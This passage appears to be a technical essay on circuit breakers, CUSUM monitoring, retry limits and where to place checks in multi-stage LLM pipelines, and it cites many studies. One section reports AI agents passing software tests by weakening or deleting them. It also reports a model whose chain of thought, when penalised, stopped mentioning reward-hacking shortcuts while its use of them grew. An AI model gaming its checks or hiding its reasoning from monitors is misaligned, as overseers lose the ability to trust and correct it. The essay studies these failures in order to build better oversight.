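| 10% | 7 in a million |
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 50% | 59% |

If the normal failure rate is 10%, the second row is the chance of a false trip per window. Each new output creates a new window, so a pipeline with 1,000 outputs a day has at most a 0.7% chance of a false trip per day, which puts false trips at least 140 days apart on average. If the normal failure rate were 30%, the breaker would trip falsely several times a day.

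Real failures come in clusters, which makes false trips more common. If the extraction stage takes 12 figures from each filing, one unreadable scan could produce 12 failures in a row and trip the breaker. Counting each filing once, however many of its figures fail, avoids this.

A high threshold costs time and lets more errors through. A gate with detection rate d blocks d wrong outputs for every 1 − d that escape. By the time it has blocked T wrong outputs, about

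T·(1 − d)/d

have escaped. At a detection rate of 75%, this is 3.3 for a threshold of ten blocks and 1.7 for a threshold of five. At a detection rate of 25%, ten blocks would come with 30 escapes.

HiveMind's threshold is also too high for many content faults. In the invented extraction stage, 2% of figures are wrong on a normal day and the gate blocks 75% of them, so 1.5% of outputs fail the check. If a fault makes half of the figures wrong, 37.5% fail, but fewer than one window in five would reach the threshold of ten failures. A breaker that trips at five failures in 20 would stop the flow after about 13 outputs on average. At the normal failure rate, it would trip falsely in only about one window in 100,000.

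That calculation assumes the gate never blocks a correct figure. If the gate blocks 5% of correct figures, the normal failure rate rises to 6.4%, and the same breaker trips falsely about once a day. A team should therefore measure how often outputs fail the check in an ordinary month before picking a threshold.

### Detecting small increases that last

If a provider changes its model and the share of failed checks rises permanently from 2% to 10%, the breaker that needs ten failures in 20 would probably not trip for months. With a threshold of four in 20, it would have a 13% chance per window of detecting the change, but it would trip falsely about every ten days at the normal 2% failure rate.

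A running-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over a longer period. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the version for pass/fail data to Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999). Each result changes a score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is after the change than before it:

- A failure adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61.
- A success adds ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085.

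Dividing by 0.085 gives convenient whole numbers. The score S starts at zero, rises by 19 after each failure and falls by 1 after each success, but never goes below zero:

S ← max(0, S + 19) after a failure
S ← max(0, S − 1) after a success

The breaker trips when S reaches 100. At the normal failure rate of 2%, S falls by 0.6 per output on average and stays near zero. At 10%, it rises by an average of 1 per output. The calculated average time to a trip is about 155,000 outputs at 2% and 96 at 10%. At 1,000 outputs a day, the breaker would on average trip falsely about once every five months and detect a rise to 10% in a little over two hours. If the failure rate jumps to 50%, the breaker trips after about 12 outputs.

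*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the general form for detecting an increase:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and k is an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. If x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, μ₀ is 0.02 and k is 0.03, the formula gives the score above divided by 20, with a threshold of 5. The common settings mentioned in the paper, half a standard deviation for k and four for the threshold, would be a poor choice here because a single failure would trip the breaker. The standard deviation of a pass/fail result at a 2% failure rate is 0.14, so the threshold would be only 0.56.

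CUSUM also depends on a correct baseline. If the normal failure rate is 5% rather than the assumed 2%, the breaker with weights of 19 and −1 trips falsely about once every 600 outputs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or drift. A sensible arrangement is for CUSUM to alert a person to small changes, and for the automatic stop to trigger only at a threshold that normal drift can't reach.

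### Why retries weaken a gate

Retrying is usually right when a request fails because a connection dropped. Without HiveMind's automatic retries, seven of the 11 simulated agents failed, a larger effect than removing any other single component. Retrying after a failed content check adds risk, however, because the gate may misjudge each new answer.

Suppose a stage can't read a filing and produces a different wrong figure on every try. If the gate misses 5% of wrong figures independently, the chance that at least one gets through in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% after one try, 14% after three and 40% after ten. Without a limit on retries, the gate will eventually release a wrong figure.

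A stage that is sometimes right also gains from retries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for both effects. Let p be the chance that a try is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that a try is right and accepted is a = τp. The chance that it is accepted at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). With up to N tries, the probability of releasing a right answer is

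(a/s)·[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one try, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. More tries bring the bracket closer to 1 but leave a/s unchanged. For example, if a stage is right in 20% of tries and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a/s is 83%. Going from one try to ten raises the chance of releasing a right answer from 19% to 77%, and the chance of releasing a wrong one from 4% to 16%.

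The main reason to cap retries is that real inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose the stage always reads 950 of 1,000 filings correctly and always misreads the other 50, each time in a new way. The gate still passes 95% of correct figures and 5% of wrong ones, and the stage retries only the blocked figures.

| Try | Right figures released | Wrong figures released | Right figures per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
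| 1 | 902.5 | 2.5 | 361 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.05 |

The easy filings pass early, so later tries are mostly on hopeless ones. If the gate passes right figures with probability t and wrong ones with probability m, each try multiplies the ratio in the last column by (1 − t)/(1 − m), which here is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If one wrong figure is as bad as a person having to enter h right figures by hand, another try is worthwhile only while the ratio exceeds h. With h = 10, the cap should be two tries. With h = 20, the stage should not retry, and with h = 400, it should not run without a person.

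*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reached the same conclusion for model-written programs checked by unit tests. With Llama 3.1 70B and Code Llama 7B, the rate of false positives (wrong programs that passed the tests) rose with the number of tries, and when a false positive was harmful enough, the best number of tries was zero.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematics solutions that a verifier had accepted. They rejected 28% when two tries had given one pass and one failure, 35% when the first pass came at the third or fourth try, and 49% when it came between the fifth and the eighth. The models in this work were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to current ones. Two language models that judged the last group of solutions rejected only 24% and 13% of them. A team that uses a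 model to measure its gate's escape probability could therefore greatly underestimate it.

The 40% figure for ten tries is a worst case, because it assumes that each try produces a new wrong answer and that the gate's verdicts are independent. If a stage repeats the same wrong figure and the gate is a fixed program, the verdict will be the same on every retry. Language-model judges also miss some of the same errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight judges. Such an answer may pass on the first try, and adding more judges doesn't help.

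Retries can also hide a fault from the breaker. If a fault makes half of all filings unreadable and the stage retries without limit, every filing eventually passes. A breaker that counts only final results then records no failures, even though half of the released figures are wrong. With a cap of three tries, 43% of filings fail all three, which is still below HiveMind's threshold of 50%. But 71% of the individual tries fail, so a breaker that counts every rejected try would trip.

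Counting every try also raises the normal failure rate, from 9.5% to 16% in the example with 50 unreadable filings, so the threshold has to be based on tries as well. Counting only the first try for each filing is simpler.

The cap on attempts belongs in ordinary code, where a model can't override it. *VReAct* (2026) sets its caps as named constants and reports a failed step as failed. It argues that agents fabricate values when they replace a failed step with an easier one without reporting the change.

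Retries don't fix some failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that when a tool was broken, a retry fetched the same broken result. A breaker helped in that case by ending the run early. In five runs where an agent was stuck in a loop, the breaker stopped the agent after exactly ten steps, compared with 30 without it.

### Training a model against its check

A stage that can change its own check can pass more easily by doing so than by correcting its output. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), some agents that had to repair failing software tests succeeded by weakening what a test checked or by deleting it.

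Training a model against a check has a similar effect, even if the model can't touch the check. Over a very large number of attempts, training makes whatever passes more likely. Suppose 5% of a stage's figures are wrong and the gate detects 75% of those errors. If training removed exactly the errors that the gate detects, the share of wrong figures would fall to 1.25%. But the gate would miss all the remaining errors, so the breaker behind it would have no failures to count.

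*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

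A monitor that detects shortcuts only from mentions in the model's output would therefore have missed at least 11.2% of them at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, but it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on this question as inconsistent. For a pipeline, the safest course is to keep at least one check that is never used in training or retries, and to compare its failure rate with the gate's.

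### A test with 23 planted faults

Paul and Nandy tested breakers and four other defences by planting faults in a system of six components: a router for incoming questions, a document retriever, a component that reorders the retrieved documents, a text generator, a component that calls four outside tools, and an orchestrator. The generator ran on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both far behind current models. They designed 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their collection of incidents, including a silent swap of the embedding model, a tool that responded more and more slowly, and numbers that lost precision between components. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each defence.

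The breaker tripped after five failures in 30 seconds and sent a prepared fallback response to the components downstream. It cut the cascade depth, the number of components a failure reached, from an average of 3.8 to 0.4.

| Defence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cascade depth down 89% (± 4 points) | Under 2 ms per request, 30 seconds of fallback responses after a trip |
| Quality gates between components | Caught 73% (± 6) of silent failures | 120 ms per request (median) |
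| Separate memory, connections and rate limits for each component | Affected requests down 64% (± 5), from 78% to 28% | 18% more peak memory |
| Checks on meaning | Caught 81% (± 7) of errors that passed the schema check | 80 to 150 ms |
| Typed interfaces | Integration failures down 92% (± 3) | 5 to 15 ms per handoff |

The system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average with three or more defences, and in 28.7 minutes with unstructured monitoring alone. No single defence addressed more than 40% of the failure types, which is a reason to combine them.

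The margins of error cover chance variation between runs on this one system, not differences between systems. The baseline is also weak, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, because most production teams already use retries with growing delays. Some of the 71% reduction in recovery time would probably disappear in a comparison with a system that does this. The planted faults seem much easier to notice than real ones. Even the unprotected system recovered in under half an hour, whereas silent failures in the researchers' own collection took 4.2 days just to detect.

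A breaker that needs five failures to trip should let some of them through first, yet the average failure reached only 0.4 components. The paper does not specify whether that average includes outputs from before the trip, or how much of the reduction comes from silent faults rather than timeouts. The result is decent evidence that a breaker can stop a fault it detects, but weak evidence about wrong answers that arrive on time.

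### When only part of the flow is bad

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks breakers can make an outage worse. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022), he argues that modern systems are built to fail in part, while "circuit breakers are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures". He imagines a database that stores names from A to H on one machine, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the first machine. If the breaker treats the whole database as failed, Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them, but if it doesn't, it gives no protection.

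The same thing can happen in the extraction stage. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 daily figures come from filings with one particular layout, and the stage starts misreading all of them. The gate blocks 75 of these and lets 25 through. A breaker that trips at ten failures in 20 would almost never trip, because about 91% of all outputs still pass the gate. A breaker that trips at five in 20 would trip on most days, but it would also stop about 900 unaffected figures.

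The usual solution is narrower breakers, for example one for each tool, customer or type of claim. If each layout had its own breaker, five blocks would stop the faulty layout after about seven of its figures, or an hour and a half, and the other 900 figures would still go through. *Springdrift* has similar detectors, which flag any tool with a failure rate above 20% and any subject area with three or more failures.

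Brooker doubts that this works in general, because a client rarely knows how the service behind it is divided. A pipeline's developers often know more, since they can record the layout, tool and model version for every output. But they can't see inside a model provider's systems. When infrastructure bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, customers couldn't tell which requests went to the faulty servers. CUSUM on the whole flow works better for a fault like that.

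Narrow breakers add few false trips because each output still enters only one window, and each false trip stops less of the flow. But they take longer to react. A customer who sends four filings a week takes five weeks to fill a window of 20, so that customer's breaker should use a different rule, such as tripping after two or three failures in a row. If several narrow breakers trip within a short time, the trips probably share a cause, and a broader breaker can stop the whole stage.

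### When a fuse is better

A self-resetting breaker suits faults that go away without help. An overloaded server recovers once the requests stop, so a trial request after ten seconds makes sense. Faults caused by a new filing layout or a change of model last until somebody deals with them.

In that situation, a breaker that resets too easily can be useless. Suppose a fault makes half of the figures wrong, and the breaker trips after about 13 outputs but resets ten seconds later because its old canary filings all pass. It would trip about 75 times a day and let 1.7 wrong figures through each time, for a total of 125 a day, exactly as many as with no breaker. A fuse would let 1.7 through only once, because it doesn't reset itself.

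A fuse is therefore better when the likely cause is a lasting change, or when nobody has known answers for the kind of input that failed. It is also better when one wrong output can do damage that is hard to undo, as with a payment. The drawback is the wait for a person to reset it. A false trip at two in the morning may stop work until morning, so a fuse needs a lower false-trip rate than a breaker whose false trips last ten seconds.

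A pipeline can combine automatic and manual resets by letting a breaker reset itself after its first trip but requiring a person to reset it if it trips again within a day. Temporary faults then resolve without human intervention, and a person deals with lasting ones after the second trip.

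## Where in the pipeline to place the checks

Checking every output at every handoff is expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that verifying one output of the small Llama-3.1-8B with language models could multiply its cost by up to 53 and its response time by up to 29. Most teams therefore have to choose where to check. The $71.2 billion example comes from the most detailed experiment on this choice.

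### A false figure followed through four stages

Singh and Pawar ran GPT-4o-mini at all four stages and gave the pipeline 140 questions about company filings. The questions came from FinanceBench, a public test set with known answers. Right after the extraction stage, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The later stages then worked from the altered text.

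Two checkers read the output of every stage. One, GPT-4o, looked for suspicious claims without access to any source. The other, a simple program, compared the numbers with the known answers, passages from the filing, and the extraction stage's original output.

| Output of | GPT-4o detected | Program detected | At least one detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analysis | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
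| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the analysis stage. The cost figure illustrates why. Anyone with the filing can look up $71.2 billion, but checking the 8.3% rise takes both years' costs and a calculation, and no table in the filing will confirm or refute a sentence that blames supply chains. The review stage only edits, so it made little difference. (The cost example is a change of 12.8%, smaller than the program's minimum for dollar amounts, so it seems to be an illustration and not one of the 346.)

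Some of the decline may be harmless. In a later run without any checks, about 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final report because a later stage had dropped or replaced the figure. Some of the 23.7% of errors that neither checker found at the end may therefore no longer have been in the text.

Singh and Pawar also compared five models on the extraction stage's output, where errors are easiest to see. Llama-3-70B detected 51.4% of the errors, GPT-4o 72.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. The paper breaks down the results by type of error for every model except GPT-4o. The other four detected 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar conclude that a model without the source can detect only a limited share of errors, however capable it is. That is convincing for plausible figures, unless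 the model memorized the filing in training. The detection rates are hard to interpret because the study does not report how many correct figures the models flagged, and a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

### Gates at every handoff or one check at the end

In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran all four stages under three arrangements: no checks, a program that checked the finished report against reference values, and the same program at each of the three handoffs between stages. When the program found a wrong figure at a handoff, it attached a note with the correct value for the next stage.

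| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment can't support the paper's summary, "When you verify matters more than whether you verify," because the end check ran after the last stage and only recorded what it found, without blocking or correcting any report. The 2.3-point difference from having no check can therefore only be chance variation between runs.

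An end check that blocked reports would have done much better. In the first experiment, the comparison program still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final reports, so a blocking check with that detection rate would let through at most a third of them. That is about twice the gates' 16.2% but far below 58.4%. Somebody would also have to redo the blocked reports.

The gates appeared to reduce quality by half a point compared with the end check. Singh and Pawar attribute this mainly to 87 of the 266 errors the gates caught, where the next stage dropped the false figure but did not insert the right one, leaving a gap in the report. They propose giving the next stage the correct value directly instead of relying on it to follow a note. The model that scored quality also had no source, so its scores could not reflect whether a report was true. Some of the drop may also be noise. The reports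 with no check and with an end check came from the same process, yet their scores differ by 0.28, more than the 0.23 between no check and gates.

A real deployment may not have the reference values that made the gates so effective. FinanceBench supplies the answers and their supporting passages, but a company processing a new filing has only the filing. Its gate must first find the right row and column, which is the task the extraction stage got wrong. The gates' reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, or one in 266, offers little reassurance, because 266 is also the number of planted errors caught. The rate therefore seems to leave out the correct figures that the gates could have flagged.

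### What the later gates added

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar treat the remainders as escape probabilities and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

They compare this product with the 16.2% of errors that survived, and attribute the gap to rounding and unit conversion. But the product is the predicted chance of an error getting past all three gates, so it implies that the gates together catch 89% of errors. The measured share was 76.9%, barely more than the first gate caught alone. The later gates found only five of the 85 errors that the first gate missed. They would have found about 48 if their misses had been independent of the first gate's. The overlap is unsurprising because all three gates ran the same program with the same reference values, so a unit that the program can't convert at the first handoff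 will also fail at the second.

The 10.7% figure also makes the third gate look worse than it was, because it is a share of all 346 errors. Only 24.6% of those errors were still in the writing stage's output, so the gate flagged about 44% of the errors that reached it. By the same measure, the second gate flagged about 74%.

Flagging the same errors again may have been useful. After the first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, 70.2% were still in the analysis stage's output, so that stage often repeated a false figure despite the note. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate flagged many of them again. Singh and Pawar advise teams to invest in the first gate first, but they never tested it alone, so nobody knows how close it would have come to 16.2%. A gate that blocks or replaces the false figure would probably need fewer repeat checks.

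The design also favours the first gate because every error arose in the first stage. A gate there can't catch an arithmetic mistake that the analysis stage makes later. Ro and colleagues planted faults at every stage of more than 100 branching pipelines. They altered a stage's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then measured how much the accuracy of the final answer fell. Faults in the last stage did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later stages often repaired them.

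With a limited budget, Ro and colleagues prioritize checking the last stage, then the first, then the middle stages with the most inputs. This gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks. The finding about the last stage is partly true by construction, since replacing that stage's output replaces the answer. The last stage is still worth checking, because no later stage can repair its mistakes.

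Singh and Pawar measured how easy an error is to detect at each handoff, and Ro and colleagues measured how the harm from a fault depends on where it starts. Deciding sensibly where to place checks requires both measurements. The part of Singh and Pawar's advice that still holds is to check a claim before a step that makes it hard to check.

### Weighing the cost of a check against the loss it prevents

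Suppose a pipeline produces N reports. Let nᵢ be the number of errors that arise in stage i, dᵢⱼ the chance that a check at handoff j detects such an error, Lᵢ the loss if the error escapes, and cⱼ the cost of one check. A single check at handoff j is then worth

Vⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢ·dᵢⱼ·Lᵢ − N·cⱼ

where the sum covers the stages before the handoff. If false alarms are common, the cost of clearing them has to come off as well.

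Here is an example with invented numbers. In 1,000 reports, the extraction stage makes 20 errors, the analysis stage 10 and the writing stage 20. A check detects 75% of the errors from the stage just before it, 50% of those from one stage earlier, and 25% of those from two stages earlier. It costs $1 per report at each of the first two handoffs and $2 at the third, where a model has to find the claims in the prose.

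After the third handoff, a final step either saves the report as an internal draft or sends it to investors. In a draft, a person eventually finds and repairs each error. This costs $20 for a writing error, $100 for an analysis error and $200 for an extraction error, which requires redoing all the later work. Once the report has gone to investors, every error costs $2,000.

| Position of the check | Errors caught | Net value, internal draft | Net value, sent to investors |
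|---|---|---|---|
| After extraction | 15 | $2,000 | $29,000 |
| After analysis | 17.5 | $1,750 | $34,000 |
| After writing | 25 | −$200 | $48,000 |

For a draft, the best single position for a check is right after extraction, because the most damaging errors start there. A check after writing would use more resources than it saves. When the last step is irreversible, an error does the same damage wherever it began. The best position is then the last handoff, because only a check there can catch all three kinds of error. This holds even though that check takes twice the resources and misses three quarters of the extraction errors.

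The team should then add a second check after extraction. This new check would catch 11.25 more errors if the two checks' misses were independent, and 10 more if the final check caught only extraction errors that the new one also catches. The new check costs $1,000 and would save at least $20,000.

A check just before an irreversible action can take very little time. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete or overwrite files, before an agent runs them. On 9,930 commands, it detected 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, taking under three milliseconds per command. All the false alarms came from the part that looks up a command's options in the tool's help text. The checks on syntax and on whether the program exists raised none, so they can safely block a command while the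 options check only warns.

Althoubi also tested edits to program files. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never corrupted a file, because they failed with an error when the text didn't match. Similarly, a payment instruction could repeat the supplier's name and the invoice amount, so that a program can compare them with the records before any money moves. Althoubi's program checks only whether an action can be carried out as written, so it would pass a valid command that does the wrong thing.

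Checking a whole plan before anything runs would be safer still, but it requires the complete plan in advance, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out. An agent that decides as it goes has no such plan, so it needs a check before each action, because checking the finished record comes too late to prevent harm.

### How many steps between checks

In a long chain of similar steps, the problem is how far apart to put the checks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an answer from an older rule for how often a computer should save its work. Suppose each step fails with probability ε, and a check after every k steps costs as much as c steps. If the check fails, the pipeline repeats those k steps. They are all right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so they take 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average, each costing k + c. The expected cost of n steps is

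T(k) = (n/k)·(k + c)·(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Checking more often costs more but reduces the work that has to be repeated after an error. When errors are rare and checks are not too expensive, the best spacing is about √(c/ε) steps, where c is the cost of a check relative to a step and ε is the error rate per step. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers, where it made an error in 4.9% of steps. If a check costs as much as one step, the predicted total cost is 33.6 steps with a check after every step, 24.4 with a check every four steps and 38.0 with a single check at the end. They measured 24.2 for checks every four steps.

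The segment check in this test was an error-free program, and the researchers set its cost. In practice, checking four steps often costs more than checking one. Zhao and colleagues show that if the cost grows in proportion to the segment's length, checking after every step is best. The formula also assumes that an error stays visible until the next check, but the analysis and writing stages hide errors.

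Some handoffs may be unnecessary. In another test, GPT-6 Astra was given 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. With one call for each whole chain, it got 65 final answers right. Working step by step with a check, it got all 70 right but used about two and a half times as many input tokens. The difference of five chains could be chance, so a team with a strong model should try merging stages before adding checks between them.

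Checks also help a team learn which stage is at fault. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) builds on factory inspection research going back to 1964 and shows that final results carry less information about a stage the further back it is. If a stage turns good work into bad, or bad into good, 10% of the time, only 64% of the information about earlier stages gets through. After three such stages 26% is left, so a team would need roughly four times as many finished reports to notice a fault. Even spacing is best if all stages lose information at the same rate; otherwise the checks should be closer together where the loss is greatest. The loss is a nuisance in a four-stage pipeline, but over dozens of stages it can make tracing a fault from final results alone practically impossible.

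### When a check may have stopped working

The calculations so far treat each check's detection rate as known and fixed. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) study a pipeline in which the check that uses the fewest resources can deteriorate without anyone noticing. For example, a set of automated tests might depend on the same faulty tool as the stage it checks.

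In their model, every output is either right or wrong. A stage makes a new error with probability g, and a check catches an inherited one with probability ρ. If mₜ is the share of wrong outputs after stage t, then

mₜ₊₁ = g + (1 − g)·(1 − ρ)·mₜ

In a long chain, the share of outputs with errors settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ), where g is the chance that a stage introduces an error and ρ is the fraction of inherited errors that each check catches. If g is 10%, the share settles at 36% when checks catch 20% of inherited errors and at 16% when they catch 60%. Without checks, it approaches 100%. Even perfect checks leave it at 10%, because checks in this model never catch an error that the current stage has just made.

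At each step, a controller picks one of four options, listed from least to most expensive: no check, a cheap test, an independent reviewer, or repeating the work and comparing the results. The controller can't directly measure whether the cheap test has degraded, so it relies on a warning sign that, in the main scenario, appears in 90% of steps when the test is degraded and 2% when it is healthy. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of degradation from these signs. With the costs and catch rates that Anand and Singh chose, the cheap test is the best option when that probability is below about 35%, and repeating the work is best when it is higher.

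They also assume that the test has a 3% chance per step of switching between healthy and degraded. If the controller starts out 5% sure that the test has degraded, one warning raises that probability to 79%, and the controller switches to the expensive check. One step without a warning then lowers the probability to 26%, and the controller switches back to the cheap check.

Anand and Singh compared this rule with the best fixed mixture of checks that used the same amount of resources. In six simulated scenarios, the rule reduced the share of wrong outputs by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, with the largest reduction from 18.3% to 13.7%. It gave no gain in two scenarios, one where the warning carried no information and one where the test that used fewer resources remained the best choice even when degraded.

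The model assumes that new errors and missed catches are independent once the state of the test is known. If a stage and its check run on the same AI model, they may fail together, which would break this assumption. Anand and Singh simulated groups of eight agents that sometimes all failed at once, and the average share of wrong outputs stayed close to the predicted 16.8%. But they held each agent's failure rate constant and did not simulate the kind of correlation that weakens a gate, where the checks miss the errors that the stages are most likely to make.

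Since the costs and catch rates are invented too, the size of the gain can't be used to predict the gain in a real pipeline. The study also covers only which check to use at a given step, not how to spread checks over the stages. It supports using a better, more costly check when there is evidence that the usual one has failed. The canaries and distribution tests that teams already run could supply that evidence.

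### Checks written along with the plan

Some pipelines have no fixed stages because a model draws up a new plan for every task, so nobody can place the checks in advance. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) has the planning model write them instead. Its system, VeriMAP, gives each subtask named output fields and a set of tests. The tests are short Python programs where code can check the output, and written criteria for a second model to apply where it can't. An output must pass every test. After three failed attempts at a subtask, the planner revises the whole plan.

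One of their examples asks for a value of x at which the following equation has no solution, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the model doing the subtask gave both values as answers. At x = −2, however, the numerator is also zero, and the equation holds for every a. A general-purpose verifier given only the fraction step approved the wrong answer. VeriMAP's plan had passed the original equation to the next step, where the planner's test exposed the mistake. Giving the review stage a copy of the filing would have the same effect in the financial pipeline.

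With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks, VeriMAP scored higher than the same setup with general-purpose verifiers on all five test sets. Its lead was smallest on questions about news articles (78.2% against 77.6%) and largest on olympiad mathematics (41.2% against 29.0%). But GPT-4.1 alone scored 40.8% on the olympiad problems, almost the same as VeriMAP. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the planner, the version with general-purpose verifiers scored higher on the news questions, with 79.0% against VeriMAP's 64.6%.

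Many wrong answers still passed VeriMAP's tests. Xu and colleagues report 55.4% false passes on the olympiad problems, apparently as a share of all tasks. VeriMAP got 58.8% of the tasks wrong, so about 94% of its wrong answers passed. On a set of hard programming tasks, about 39% of its wrong answers passed, while every wrong answer got past the general-purpose verifiers. Retries inflate these figures, as they do with any fallible check. But the difference between the olympiad and programming results suggests that planned checks are most valuable where a program can run the result, and that a planner that can't solve a problem often can't write a good test for it either.

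### Checks that compete with the work

Checks use tokens that could otherwise go to the work itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a handoff where a fixed token budget has to cover a summary of the earlier work, the next stage's output, a check and one retry. Even a check with a high detection rate is worthwhile only if the stage fails less often with the check and a smaller working budget than it would if all the tokens went to the work.

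*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares verification with a longer first attempt on a set of mathematics problems. Verifying only selected answers gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for verifying every answer. Selective verification also used 26.8% fewer tokens after the first attempt and turned fewer right answers into wrong ones (1.0% against 2.2%). Allowing a longer first attempt gave 76.0% accuracy and used 28% fewer tokens in total than selective verification. The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, but the token savings from a longer first attempt are a good reason to tune a stage before adding a verifier, at least where the stage has everything it needs to find the answer.

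Choosing better targets for checks can also help more than adding checks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written practice websites for agents and directs follow-up checks to the kinds of defect that an earlier finding makes likely. This raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 70.4% to 87.4%, with nearly the same token budget as a single verifying model.

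A pipeline can save time by starting later stages while a verifier is still checking an earlier stage's output. Ro and colleagues do this, and discard the later stages' results if the verifier changes that output. On programming tasks, this cut the average time to a verified answer by 48.7%. If a verifier leaves 80% of outputs unchanged, a fifth of the work started early is wasted. Irreversible steps, such as payments, must still wait for the verifier.

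### Merges and shared memory

Singh and Pawar tested only a straight chain, but they recommend gates before every merge in a branching pipeline. Ro and colleagues' results support this, since faults did more harm in stages with many inputs. The number of stages that read an output made little difference. However, Ro and colleagues measured harm to one final answer, so there is still good reason to check a shared figure before the branches divide if those branches produce separate reports.

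Suppose three branches each deliver a wrong result 5% of the time, and a writing stage combines them. Without checks, 14.3% of the combined texts contain an error. If a gate on each branch catches 75% of the errors, that falls to 3.7%. A single check after the merge that catches half of the bad texts would leave 7.1%, while a gate on only one branch would leave 10.9%. A team that can run only one check should put it after the merge, unless one branch is much less reliable than the others.

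Networks in which agents keep reading each other's messages are harder to analyse. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models agents that move towards their neighbours' beliefs while a verifier pulls them towards the truth after a delay. If the pull is too strong or too late, it responds to errors that have already changed, and the beliefs swing back and forth more and more widely. In an exploratory test with numerical estimates, five of six language models showed wider swings at longer delays, but a larger test with factual questions was inconclusive.

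Itkin also asks where to put a fixed number of agents that have access to verified evidence. Adding them one at a time, each where it helps most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement in a simplified measure of how well the network holds together. The guarantee doesn't cover the actual error.

Singh and Pawar also recommend checking before any write to shared memory, where a false figure can reach every later run that reads it. Suppose 2% of stored figures are wrong, each use of a wrong one costs $20, and a check costs $1 and catches 75% of errors. By the placement formula, the check saves an average of 30 cents if one later run will use the figure and $1.20 if four will, so it is worth its price only in the second case.

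## Labelling and holding back unverified output

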